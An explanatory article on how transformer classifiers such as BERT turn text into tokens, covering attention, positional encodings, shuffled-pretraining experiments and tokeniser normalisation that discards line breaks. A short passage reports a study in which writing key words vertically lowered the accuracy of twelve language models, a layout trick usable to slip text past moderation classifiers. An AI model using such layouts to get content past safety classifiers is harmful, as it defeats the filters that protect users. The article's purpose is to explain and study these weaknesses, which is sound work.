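# How transformer text classifiers turn text into a sequence of tokens, and why unusual layout makes them fail

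## From a string of characters to a label

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Mail providers use classifiers to detect spam, shops to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable (sentiment analysis), and social networks to find comments that break their rules (moderation). The usual tool is a transformer, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

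A token is one unit of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. A transformer receives a comment as a list of numbered tokens, not as the shapes a reader sees on the page. This difference rarely matters for ordinary prose. But when a word is written down the page, one letter under another, most readers still recognize it, while its tokens may have little in common with the usual ones. Classifiers sometimes mislabel text that people read without trouble, and the explanation starts with how computers store text.

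### Text as a single row of characters

Computers store text by giving each character a number, called a code point. Unicode, the international standard for this numbering, has room for 1,114,112 code points. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the standard's chapter on its own design, describes plain text as "a pure sequence of character codes". Plain text does not include font, size or position on the screen. A separate program, the renderer, turns the codes into visible shapes, and two renderers may draw the same codes quite differently as long as both results are legible.

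A line break is also a character in the string. Unix systems and current Macs use a line feed (number 10), Windows uses a carriage return (number 13) followed by a line feed, and old Macs used a carriage return alone, according to the Unicode Consortium's guidelines for programmers. The word "sun" typed across the page is a string of three characters (115, 117, 110). Typed on a Unix machine with one letter per line, it is a string of five (115, 10, 117, 10, 110).

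Nothing in the longer string marks the three letters as a column. The column appears when a renderer starts each new line at the left margin. If the word "sea" is written downwards beside "sun", the stored order becomes s, space, s, line feed, u, space, e, line feed, n, space, a. The "u" of "sun" is now four places after its "s", with the "s" of "sea" in between. In a wide table, hundreds of characters can separate two cells of one column, and whether the columns line up on screen may depend on the font.

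Unicode also assigns different numbers to letters that look the same in most fonts, such as the Latin "o", the Cyrillic "o" and the Greek omicron.

### One sentence on its way to a label

*Behind the pipeline*, part of a course by Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of models, shows the numbers at every stage of a small sentiment classifier. The classifier is DistilBERT, a compact relative of the BERT model described below, and one of the sample sentences is "I hate this so much!"

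The first program to handle the sentence is the tokeniser, which runs before the neural network and turns the string into tokens. It produces eight:

| Token | CLS | i | hate | this | so | much | ! | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 101 | 1045 | 5223 | 2023 | 2061 | 2172 | 999 | 102 |

The tokeniser added two of these tokens, CLS (for "classification") at the start and SEP (for "separator") at the end. It also changed the capital letter to lower case, and no token stands for a space. Each number only gives a token's position in the vocabulary. Machine Learning Mastery's *A Complete Introduction to Using BERT Models* lists "love" as 2293, and the difference between 2293 and 5223 has no meaning.

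Here each word is one token, which is common for frequent words. The same tokeniser splits "HuggingFace", from the course's other sample sentence, into two tokens. *Hugging Face Transformers Tutorial* (Oh, 2026) shows a tokeniser that keeps capitals splitting "Hugging" alone into "Hu" and "gging". These units, whether whole words or fragments, are called subwords, and the tokeniser's makers choose them by how often they occur in sample text.

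Next, the model uses each token number to look up a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in this model) called the token's embedding, whose values were learned in training. The model also adds a signal for the token's place in the sequence. The rest of the network works from the 768 numbers stored for token 5223, not from the letters h, a, t and e. If the tokeniser had split the word differently, the network would have started from different vectors.

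### What attention computes

An embedding is the same wherever its token occurs, so something has to bring in the context. In a transformer that is attention, which Vaswani and colleagues define with one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are all the queries, keys and values stacked up. To update the vector for "hate", the model compares that token's query with the key of every token in the sentence, including "hate" itself. It compares them by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A high score means a good match.

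The model then divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query or key. Without this, long vectors would give very large scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would leave training with almost no signal to learn from. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new vector for "hate" is the weighted average of all the value vectors. Each token's new vector therefore draws most on the tokens that match it best.

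The base version of BERT has twelve layers, each of which runs twelve such computations in parallel. After each round of attention, a small network processes each token's vector separately. By the last layer, the vector for "hate" depends on the whole sentence.

An attention layer links any two tokens in a single step, however far apart they are, whereas earlier recurrent networks had to carry information through every position in between. A transformer could therefore in principle reassemble a word written vertically, whose letters are scattered through the sequence, but whether a given model does so depends on its training. Linking every pair of tokens also means that the computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the number of tokens.

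### The summary vector and the label

After the last layer, the model has one vector per token, but the classifier needs a single vector for the whole text. BERT uses the CLS token's vector. CLS has no meaning of its own, so training can make its vector a summary of the other tokens. The alternative is to average all the token vectors. Developers call either method pooling.

ModernBERT, an encoder from December 2024, can work either way. It takes up to 8,192 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *ModernBERT* page. In describing this setting, the page warns that CLS does not draw on every token of a long text in the layers that limit attention to a local window.

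The last step is a linear layer, which holds one row of learned weights for each label. A label's score is the dot product of its row with the summary vector. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) writes the whole step as softmax(CWᵀ), where C is the summary vector and W is the table of weights. With two labels and 768 numbers per vector, W has 1,536 entries.

For "I hate this so much!", the DistilBERT model gives a score of 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive. Softmax converts these scores to 0.9995 and 0.0005, and the program prints "NEGATIVE". Softmax outputs add up to 1 for any input, even a garbled one, so a value near 1 shows only that one score was much higher than the other.

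### Encoders and decoders

The transformer of 2017 had an encoder, in which every token can attend to every other, and a decoder, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The decoder has this restriction because it produces text one token at a time and must not have access to what comes next. To enforce it, the model sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

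Later designers mostly kept only the encoder, as in BERT, or only the decoder, as in the GPT models. Developers can also add a classification layer to a decoder. That layer usually takes the vector of the last token, because only that position can draw on the entire text.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

All the matrices and embeddings start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, needs no labels. An encoder is trained to fill in blanks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example "I love this red car". A mask token replaces "love", the model predicts the missing token from the tokens on both sides, and the weights are adjusted to make the right answer more probable.

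Devlin and colleagues had the model predict 15% of tokens this way. They masked only 80% of those, replaced 10% with random tokens and left 10% unchanged, because the mask never appears in the texts the finished model handles. A decoder is pretrained to predict each token from the ones before it.

BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from a collection of books and the English Wikipedia. The team kept only the running passages from Wikipedia and dropped lists, tables and headers. That was sensible for learning about sentences, but it left little text in which position on the page carries meaning, and a model can hardly learn to use a pattern that its training data rarely contains.

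In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer adds the linear layer and continues training the whole model on labelled examples of the task. Only the linear layer starts from scratch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the typical number of examples needed at a few thousand. Devlin and colleagues reported that anyone with the pretrained model could repeat each of their results within an hour on one of Google's AI processors, or a few hours on a graphics card.

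The method spread partly because it performed well. On GLUE, a set of English language tasks, the base version of BERT averaged 79.6, against 75.1 for OpenAI's first GPT and 74.0 for the best earlier systems. On the task with the least data, about 2,500 training examples, BERT scored 66.4 and GPT 56.0. The two models had nearly the same architecture apart from GPT's restriction on attention, but their pretraining tasks also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to two-way attention alone. The method was also practical for developers, who could adapt one pretrained model to many tasks with little extra training instead of relying on specialists to design a network for each.

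Chang and Bergen (2023) note in their survey, *Language Model Behavior*, that fine-tuned models tend to learn accidental links between features of the text and the labels in their training set. A classifier that relies on a few telling words will do well on similar test data, but it has little else to use when those words appear in an unusual form.

### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

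Large language models provide a second way to get a label. These models have billions of parameters and are mostly decoders. The user describes the task in the prompt, lists the permitted labels and asks for one, which the model generates as text. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no examples and few-shot prompting if it contains some, and neither changes the model's weights.

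*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares the two routes on four English datasets. It tests three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT) against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The accuracy measure is macro F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and gives every label equal weight.

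| Dataset and task | Best encoder, F1 | Best prompted model, F1 | Encoders, cost per million texts | Prompted models, cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 94.84 | 96.48 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2, short review phrases | 94.42 | 94.41 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG News, news topics | 94.63 | 91.35 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia, 14 subject classes | 99.40 | 98.83 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

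The cost difference is large in every case, while the accuracy difference is small except on news topics. The speed difference is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The encoders were faster on short texts, but on the long IMDB reviews GPT-4o had a median response time of 345 milliseconds, while BERT, running on two virtual processors, took 480. The prices date from January 2026 and stronger models have appeared since, so the results for prompted models will become outdated sooner than those for encoders.

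A small fine-tuned encoder was still a reasonable choice in 2026 for assigning labels from a fixed list to a high volume of incoming text. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025), for example, describes a project that built its own models on the BERT design and compared them with BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The project chose encoders because its task was to interpret text, not write it.

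The two routes are also becoming less distinct. McCormick (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Llama 3 for Sentence Classification*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter decoder as a classifier in place of the 110-million-parameter BERT. Conversely, in *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025), a fine-tuned ModernBERT gave its label by filling in a masked word, and this matched or beat the usual added layer on many common benchmarks.

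Large prompted decoders still receive their text through a tokeniser, as BERT does. *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve of them, including GPT-4o, on texts in which two or four important words were written vertically, a format the paper describes as easy for people to read. All twelve lost accuracy on all five datasets, which covered sentiment, toxic comments, grammar and question answering.

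## How a transformer knows the order of tokens

In an encoder such as BERT, each layer updates the vectors of all the tokens together, so the first and last words of a comment can directly affect each other. People often describe text classifiers as reading from left to right, which is wrong for this kind of model. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) contrasts updating all the tokens together with the approach of recurrent networks, which work through a text step by step.

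The attention formula doesn't account for token order. An encoder can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" only because its designers supply each token's position as an extra signal.

### Attention without positions

To prove this, let X be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, in order. The three learned matrices turn X into the queries Q = XW₁, the keys K = XW₂ and the values V = XW₃. A permutation matrix P is a square matrix of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in every row and column. The product PX has the rows of X in a new order. Multiplying it by the transpose Pᵀ restores the old order, so PᵀP is the identity matrix.

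The claim is that Attention(PX) = P · Attention(X). In words, reordering the input tokens reorders the output vectors in the same way and changes nothing else. Mathematicians call this permutation equivariance. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the proof in this form:

1. The reordered input has queries PXW₁ = PQ, and likewise keys PK and values PV.
2. The scores become (PQ)(PK)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ. These are the old scores with their rows and columns rearranged.
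3. Softmax treats each row separately, and an entry's weight does not depend on where in the row it stands. If A is the old table of weights, the new one is PAPᵀ.
4. The output is PAPᵀPV = PAV, which is the old output in the new order.

The small network after attention processes each token separately, so reordering its input only reorders its output. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) shows that the same holds when a layer's input is added back to its output. Reordering the tokens therefore only reorders the list each layer passes to the next, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the proof to the whole network by induction over the layers.

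A classifier then pools the token vectors into one, either by averaging them or by using the CLS token's vector. Without a position signal, neither result depends on the order of the tokens, so every rearrangement of a text gets the same label with the same score. The encoder is then a bag-of-words model, meaning that its output depends only on which tokens occur and how often. It can still use combinations, such as "not" and "good" in the same review, but it cannot determine which word "not" applies to.

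### Three tokens in two orders

In a toy model, each token's vector is a single number, with dog = 1, bites = 2 and man = 0. The learned matrices leave these numbers unchanged, so each token's query, key and value all equal its number.

To update "dog", the model multiplies its query, 1, by the three keys. The scores are 2 for "bites", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "man", and softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new number for "dog" is 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 1.58. The same steps give 1.85 for "bites" and 1.00 for "man".

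| Input | Numbers before attention | Numbers after attention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | 1, 2, 0 | 1.58, 1.85, 1.00 | 1.48 |
| man bites dog | 0, 2, 1 | 1.00, 1.85, 1.58 | 1.48 |

Each word gets the same new number in both sentences, and a classifier that works from the average has no way to separate them.

### Absolute positions

The simplest remedy is to add a vector for each position to the embedding of the token at that position. If xᵢ is the embedding of the token at position i and pᵢ is the vector for that position, the first layer receives xᵢ + pᵢ. If the position values in the toy model are 0, 0 and 3, the inputs become 1, 2, 3 for "dog bites man" and 0, 2, 4 for "man bites dog". After attention the averages are 2.79 and 3.32, so a classifier can tell the sentences apart.

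The original transformer computed its position vectors from a fixed formula. For position i, and for each pair of numbers t in a vector of length d, the pair is

sin(i / 10000^(2t/d)) and cos(i / 10000^(2t/d)).

BERT instead learns its position vectors during training, as it does its token embeddings. Devlin and colleagues sum three vectors for each token: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair. They trained BERT on inputs of at most 512 tokens. Because attention takes a lot of computation on long inputs, they used only 128 tokens for the first 90% of training steps, then the full 512 to train the remaining position vectors. A learned table like this has no vectors for positions past its end, so developers have to shorten or split longer texts.

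Adding positions to the input also affects the scores. The score between the tokens at positions m and n is a product of two sums, which expands into four terms: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. These terms don't force the model to treat two adjacent tokens at the start of a text like two adjacent tokens 300 places later, so it has to learn to do that from examples.

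### Relative positions

For grammar, the distance between two words usually matters more than their place in the document. Relative encodings therefore put the offset m − n into the attention score. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, set out several versions. An early one, by Shaw and colleagues in 2018, adds a learned vector for the offset to each key. It treats all offsets beyond a certain size as equal, on the assumption that exact distances stop mattering at long range. A simpler version, from the language model T5, leaves the queries and keys alone and adds one learned number b for each offset:

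score = q · k + b(m − n)

ALiBi, which Press and colleagues published in 2022, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between tokens instead of learning this number. This gives nearby tokens an advantage.

These methods differ on whether the value vectors should also carry positions. In Tsai and colleagues' translation and text-prediction experiments, models consistently did better when position affected the attention weights but not the values. These results suggest that position is more useful for determining which tokens to combine than as part of the information they contribute.

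### Rotary encoding

Su and colleagues introduced rotary position embedding (RoPE), the method that most large language models now use. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, rather than adding anything to the vectors.

With vectors of two numbers, which one can draw as arrows on a sheet of paper, the model turns the query at position m by m times a fixed angle θ, and the key at position n by n times θ. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and on the angle between them. Turning both by the same amount leaves that angle unchanged, so only the difference between the two rotations counts. If R(m) stands for the rotation at position m, then

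(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · (R(n − m)k).

If a query and a key are both arrows of length 1 pointing the same way, and θ = 20°, the model turns them by 20° and 80° at positions 1 and 4. They end up 60° apart, with a dot product of 0.5. At positions 101 and 104 the rotations are 2,020° and 2,080°, and the dot product is again 0.5. The score depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them, but not on where the pair is in the text.

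Real queries and keys are longer, so the model divides them into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. Pair i turns by 10000^(−2(i−1)/d) radians per token, where d is the length of the query. The first pair turns by 1 radian, or about 57°. When d is 64, the last pair turns by less than a hundredth of a degree. The fast pairs help distinguish close neighbours, and the slow ones help distinguish positions thousands of tokens apart. Su and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the score that tends to shrink as tokens move apart. Two distant tokens can still score higher than two near ones, because the bound only limits how large their score can get.

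*Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a weakness of RoPE. It makes a rule such as "attend to the token three places back" easy to learn, but a rule in which the distance changes from one text to the next is harder to learn.

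Copying a string is a task of this second kind, because the distance from each output symbol back to its source depends on the string's length. Wen and colleagues asked models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings that fitted easily within their input limits. All of them failed on a substantial share, and their accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. They failed more often on strings with more repetition. Wen and colleagues infer that the models look for a similar stretch of text and continue from there instead of locating the exact position. To fix this, Wen and colleagues propose giving each token a row number and a column number.

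### The causal mask

Decoders have a second source of information about order, the restriction that keeps each token from attending to later ones. In the formula, it is a table M added to the scores:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

The entry of M in row i and column j is 0 if j ≤ i and minus infinity if j > i. This table is called the causal mask. With it, the second step of the equivariance proof fails, because reordering the tokens rearranges the scores but not M, which depends only on positions in the list. Tsai and colleagues proved in 2019 that attention with such a mask is not permutation-equivariant.

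The toy model shows this effect when it has the mask but no position values. In "dog bites man", the first token can attend only to itself, so "dog" stays at 1.00. In "man bites dog", "dog" comes last and attends to all three tokens, so it gets 1.58. The averages for the two sentences are now 1.29 and 1.18.

The mask can reveal a token's exact position. Suppose every text begins with a special start token, and one of its value numbers is 1 where every other token has 0. If a decoder spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens, the result for that number is 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. Later layers can work out the position from that fraction.

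Decoders trained without position encoding still learn position. *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019) reported that they predicted text better than decoders with the sine and cosine formula. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compared models with 1.3 billion parameters by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The decoder without position encoding reached 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned positions and 12.51 for ALiBi.

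Haviv and colleagues then trained a small separate network to predict each token's position from its vector. In the first layer of the decoder without position encoding, the predictions were no better than chance. Within four layers the vectors carried position information, and by the middle of the network the predictions were about as accurate as for the model with learned positions. The decoder also used this information. When they shuffled the tokens before the one being predicted, the decoder's average error (the training loss) rose from about 4 to about 11.

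One explanation is that the mask lets a decoder estimate how many tokens precede each one. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that nearby tokens end up with similar vectors, which may be another clue to their position. The two ideas are compatible, since neighbouring tokens can attend to almost the same predecessors.

An encoder has no mask, so by the proof above it cannot recover order this way. Haviv and colleagues trained encoders to fill in blanks and got a perplexity of 147.18 without position encoding and 4.06 with learned positions.

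Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, argue that part of this gap comes from how many words are hidden at once. They trained small BERT models on an artificial language whose exact probabilities they could calculate. With one token hidden, the model without position information did about as well as the normal one, because the remaining words nearly determined the answer. It fell further behind as they hid more tokens. The result may not carry over fully to English, because their language had a fixed grammar and word order, but it suggests that a model with no information about order can predict a single missing word from the words around it.

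The mask lowers classification accuracy because it hides everything that comes later. Devlin and colleagues tested this with a left-to-right version of BERT trained on the same data. Its accuracy on film-review phrases was 92.1%, against 92.6% for the two-way version. On MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, its accuracy was 77.5%, against 86.5%. As in the comparison of BERT with GPT, the pretraining tasks also differed, so the mask may not explain the whole gap.

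### Three meanings of "sequential"

Much of the confusion about reading from left to right comes from using one word, "sequential", for three different things.

Every transformer receives its tokens as a list, in the order in which the characters are stored. Position encodings describe positions in this list.

Another is the order of computation. An encoder runs its layers one after another, but it can process all the tokens within a layer in parallel. A decoder generating text has to produce tokens one at a time, because each becomes part of the input for the next. A prompt is already complete, so a decoder can process the prompt's tokens in parallel. The mask ensures that the result is the same as if it had processed them one at a time.

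The last order is the one in which a person reads. A reader may go down a column, skip to a heading or follow a word written vertically. When "sun" and "sea" stand side by side as columns, as in the earlier example, their letters alternate in the stored list. A position encoding numbers that list correctly, but the numbers don't show that a person reads down each column.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

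If position encodings are all that separates an encoder from a bag of words, how much do they contribute to a typical label? The best-known attempt to find out is *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, by Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021). They pretrained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words of every sentence so that none stayed in its place. Then they fine-tuned the model on standard tasks with unshuffled text.

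For comparison, they pretrained two models on normal text, one with position encoding and one without, and fine-tuned a third model with no pretraining.

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled text | No positions | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film-review phrase favourable? | 93.75 | 90.41 | 83.21 | 82.00 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 92.45 | 89.05 | 77.59 | 62.17 |
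| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 86.08 | 82.64 | 63.35 | 65.70 |
| RTE: the same question, with little training data | 73.62 | 68.48 | 54.78 | 52.97 |
| PAWS: do two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same? | 94.49 | 89.69 | 57.22 | 56.62 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 52.45 | 31.08 | 2.37 | 8.06 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for CoLA, where 0 means no relation to human judgments and 100 means perfect agreement. CoLA scores varied widely between repeated runs, by around 21 points for the model trained on normal text.

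Shuffling the pretraining text lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average, excluding CoLA. When Sinha and colleagues kept runs of four words together while shuffling, the drop was only 1.3 points. The models trained on shuffled text were nevertheless much worse at grammar. When a distracting noun came between the subject and the verb, the normal model chose correctly between a singular and a plural verb 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the standard tasks evidently did not depend on this ability.

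In a further experiment, the team also shuffled the fine-tuning examples, then tested on normal sentences. Accuracy barely fell on QNLI or on a task about duplicate questions, and it could still exceed 80% on film reviews. Normal order during fine-tuning mattered most for CoLA, RTE and PAWS. This makes sense for PAWS, whose pairs often differ only in word order, and for CoLA, since reordering a grammatical sentence can make it ungrammatical.

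### What survived the shuffling

The model pretrained on shuffled text did far better than the one without positions, even though positions in a shuffled sentence should be useless. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffled text still contained information about order.

They trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, given only the words' vectors. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time on vectors from the normal model, 72% on vectors from the shuffled one, and 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on vectors from the one without positions.

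Much of the surviving information was there because Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokeniser split them into subwords. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed side by side in the right order, and the model could learn from them that adjacent positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some original word pairs by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled after the split, a weak signal remained, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

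They also tried harder tasks. In Winograd schemas, the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Both names fit the topic equally well, so the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom. On WinoGrande, a large collection of such problems, accuracy was 62.9% with normal pretraining, 55.7% with shuffled pretraining and 52.7% without positions. On ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test, the corresponding scores were 73.5, 61.1 and 23.8. The designers of both tests had filtered out questions that a model could answer from word associations alone.

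Fine-tuning could not make up for a missing position signal. Adding position vectors to the model that had been pretrained without them did not improve its scores, except on MNLI, where adding random noise also helped. A model seems to need far more text than a typical labelled dataset contains to learn to use positions.

### What word order is worth to a classifier

*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) fine-tuned BERT on normal examples and then shuffled the word order of the test sentences. On tasks such as MNLI and RTE, the classifiers mostly gave the same answers, even where shuffling had destroyed the meaning. A BERT model trained to judge grammar accepted 185 of 967 sentences whose three-word groups had been rearranged.

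To fix this, they added shuffled copies of training examples with an extra label, "invalid". The retrained classifiers rejected more than 92% of shuffled inputs in the grammar and inference tests, while wrongly rejecting at most 2.3% of normal ones. Retraining also reduced BERT's tendency to predict that one sentence follows from another whenever it repeats a stretch of the other's words. On pairs built to make this prediction wrong, retraining raised accuracy from 0.6% to 38%.

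BERT's architecture can therefore register word order. Whether a classifier uses it depends on whether doing so improves its predictions on the training examples, and for many examples it does not. SWAG, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, is an extreme case. A model could choose the right ending for 60% of the examples without the opening sentence, and the new training did little to make the model sensitive to that sentence's word order.

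For many labels, then, the words supply most of the evidence, whatever their order. The RoBERTa model without positions still labelled 83% of film-review phrases correctly, although it could not distinguish a phrase from the same words in a different order. The same model was almost useless at judging grammar. A classifier's usual task is more like judging sentiment than judging grammar, and training on such labels encourages a model to rely on a few decisive words.

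These experiments moved words around but left each word whole. Ravishankar and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Clouatre and colleagues, which found that rearranging text below the level of the word lowered scores on standard tasks substantially more than rearranging it over longer distances. A classifier that loses the order of the words can still have the tokens on which its label depends, but if a word's letters are scattered, the usual token for that word may no longer be in the list.

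## What is deleted before the text is split into tokens

Most tokenisers rewrite a string before they split it into tokens. This step, called normalisation, gives different versions of the same text a standard form, so that "Tea" and "tea" can share a token. In BERT it also removes line breaks, tabs and repeated spaces.

### BERT's clean-up code

The code that Google (2018) released with BERT processes a string in this order:

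1. Delete control characters, which are mostly invisible codes for devices and formatting.
2. Replace every tab, line feed, carriage return and unusual kind of space with an ordinary space.
3. Put a space on each side of every Chinese character.
4. Cut the string at the spaces and discard them. A run of ten spaces has the same effect as one.
5. In uncased models, change capitals to lower case and strip accents.
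6. Make every punctuation mark a separate piece.

A dessert menu shows the effect. In the table, · stands for a space, ↵ for a line feed and ⇥ for a tab.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Original string | Crème··brûlée,↵⇥Tea |
| Whitespace replaced | Crème··brûlée,··Tea |
| Cut at spaces | Crème / brûlée, / Tea |
| Lower case, no accents | creme / brulee, / tea |
| Punctuation separated | creme / brulee / , / tea |

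Only then does WordPiece, BERT's subword program, look up the pieces in the vocabulary and split any that are missing from it.

Some models keep capitals and accents, but uncased models remove both, so the German words "schon" (already) and "schön" (beautiful) become the same word. Google's guide to the code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), recommends uncased models for most purposes, but not for tasks such as finding names, where capitals help. A multilingual model that Google described as un-normalised keeps capitals and accents, but it uses the same whitespace code as the other models, so it also loses line breaks.

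The code treats the form feed, a page-break character in some plain-text files, as a control character and deletes it without leaving a space. If nothing else separates the last word of one page from the first word of the next, the two become one word. Hugging Face's version of the code (2018) replaces any unbroken run of more than 100 letters with a single "unknown" token, while Google's limit is 200. A faster Hugging Face version, *bert.rs*, deletes a wider range of characters, including the codes that Unicode sets aside for private symbols.

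### Two layouts with the same tokens

BERT's tokeniser discards line breaks, even when they change the meaning of a text. Suppose a guest house sign has "cats" on the first line and "no dogs" on the second, while another has "cats no" on the first line and "dogs" on the second. Most people would read the first sign as allowing cats but not dogs, and the second as the reverse. The tokeniser turns both into the same list: cats, no, dogs.

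When "sun" is written down the page, one letter per line, the tokenizer replaces the line breaks with spaces and then splits the text at the spaces. This leaves s, u and n, the same pieces it gets from "s u n" typed on one line. If "sea" is written in a second column, the pieces are s, s, u, e, n, a, and the list doesn't show whether the letters were in two columns or on one line.

Unlike a single column of English letters, a single column of Chinese characters gives BERT its usual input, because the code puts spaces around every Chinese character anyway. For example, 太陽 ("sun") gives the same two tokens whether its characters are side by side or one above the other.

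Neither more training nor a larger network can restore the difference between the two signs, because both change only what happens after tokenisation. If T is the tokeniser and f is everything after it, the classifier gives a string x the label f(T(x)). If T(x) = T(y), then f(T(x)) = f(T(y)) for any f.

This also limits accuracy. Suppose 100 documents have the same token list, and people have labelled 60 of them "invoice" and 40 "letter" because of their layout. The classifier has to give all 100 the same label, so it gets at most 60 right.

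Layout made of visible characters survives better. A vertical bar between two table cells becomes a token, because the code treats it as punctuation. A dividing line of 50 hyphens becomes 50 tokens, about a tenth of the 512 that BERT accepts.

### When a line break matters

Losing line breaks does little harm in ordinary prose. An email program may wrap a paragraph after 72 characters, for example, and where each line ends has no meaning. But line breaks can carry meaning in texts such as addresses, clinical notes, legal clauses and dialogue, according to an answer on Hugging Face's forum, *Dealing with escape characters when using models built on the BERT architecture*.

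Another forum post, *(feat Tokenizers): How to make models aware of structuring linebreaks?*, describes such a case. A developer had trained ELECTRA, an encoder whose tokeniser also drops line breaks, to find names and dates in text scanned from identity documents. The model worked well overall but sometimes failed at line ends. In the developer's made-up example, one line ends with the name "JOHN" and the next begins with the scanning error "URQA". A person can tell from the line break that "URQA" is not part of the name, but the model receives the two words with no line break between them.

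The developer then replaced every line break with a new token and trained the model again. The retrained model no longer found any names or dates. Someone pointed out in reply that BERT's pretraining had contained no line breaks, so a model would need a very large amount of text to learn a token for them. That would explain why the new token didn't help, but not necessarily why the model stopped finding names and dates. The cause may also have been an error in the training set-up, which the developer had not yet ruled out.

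Leaving out the clean-up doesn't work either. Google's code strips whitespace from each vocabulary entry as it loads the file, so the vocabulary can't contain a token for a line break. Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer*, which documents another version of the tokeniser, warns that an uncased model without the clean-up would treat every capitalised word as unknown. TensorFlow's *text.BertTokenizer* has a setting for keeping whitespace, off by default, but a pretrained BERT has no learned embedding for the whitespace tokens this adds.

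### SentencePiece and its settings

Google developed SentencePiece, a tokeniser program for machine translation, to preserve more of the original text than older tokenisers did. Kudo and Richardson (2018) point out in *SentencePiece* that older tokenisers split "Hello world." into "Hello", "world" and a full stop, without recording that no space came before the full stop. Restoring the original text then requires separate rules for each language, because English has spaces between words and Japanese does not.

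SentencePiece treats a space as an ordinary character and writes it as ▁. "Hello world." might become "Hello", "▁wor", "ld" and a full stop. Joining these tokens and turning ▁ back into a space restores the sentence. Kudo and Richardson call the method lossless, which they define as

Decode(Encode(Normalize(text))) = Normalize(text).

This guarantees that the normalised text can be recovered, but that text may differ from the original. By default, normalisation removes much of the layout. According to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*, the program applies a Unicode standard form called NFKC, with some extra treatment of spaces. Hugging Face's version of that extra treatment, in *tokenizers 0.23.1*, turns tabs, line feeds, carriage returns and form feeds into spaces. Another SentencePiece setting, also on by default, removes spaces at the start and end of a text and reduces repeated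 spaces to one.

Android includes a copy of this step (Android Open Source Project, 2018), which removes spaces at the start and end of the text and reduces each run of spaces between words to one. One of the project's tests checks that a tab between two words gives the same result as a space. With these defaults, both guest-house signs become ▁cats▁no▁dogs.

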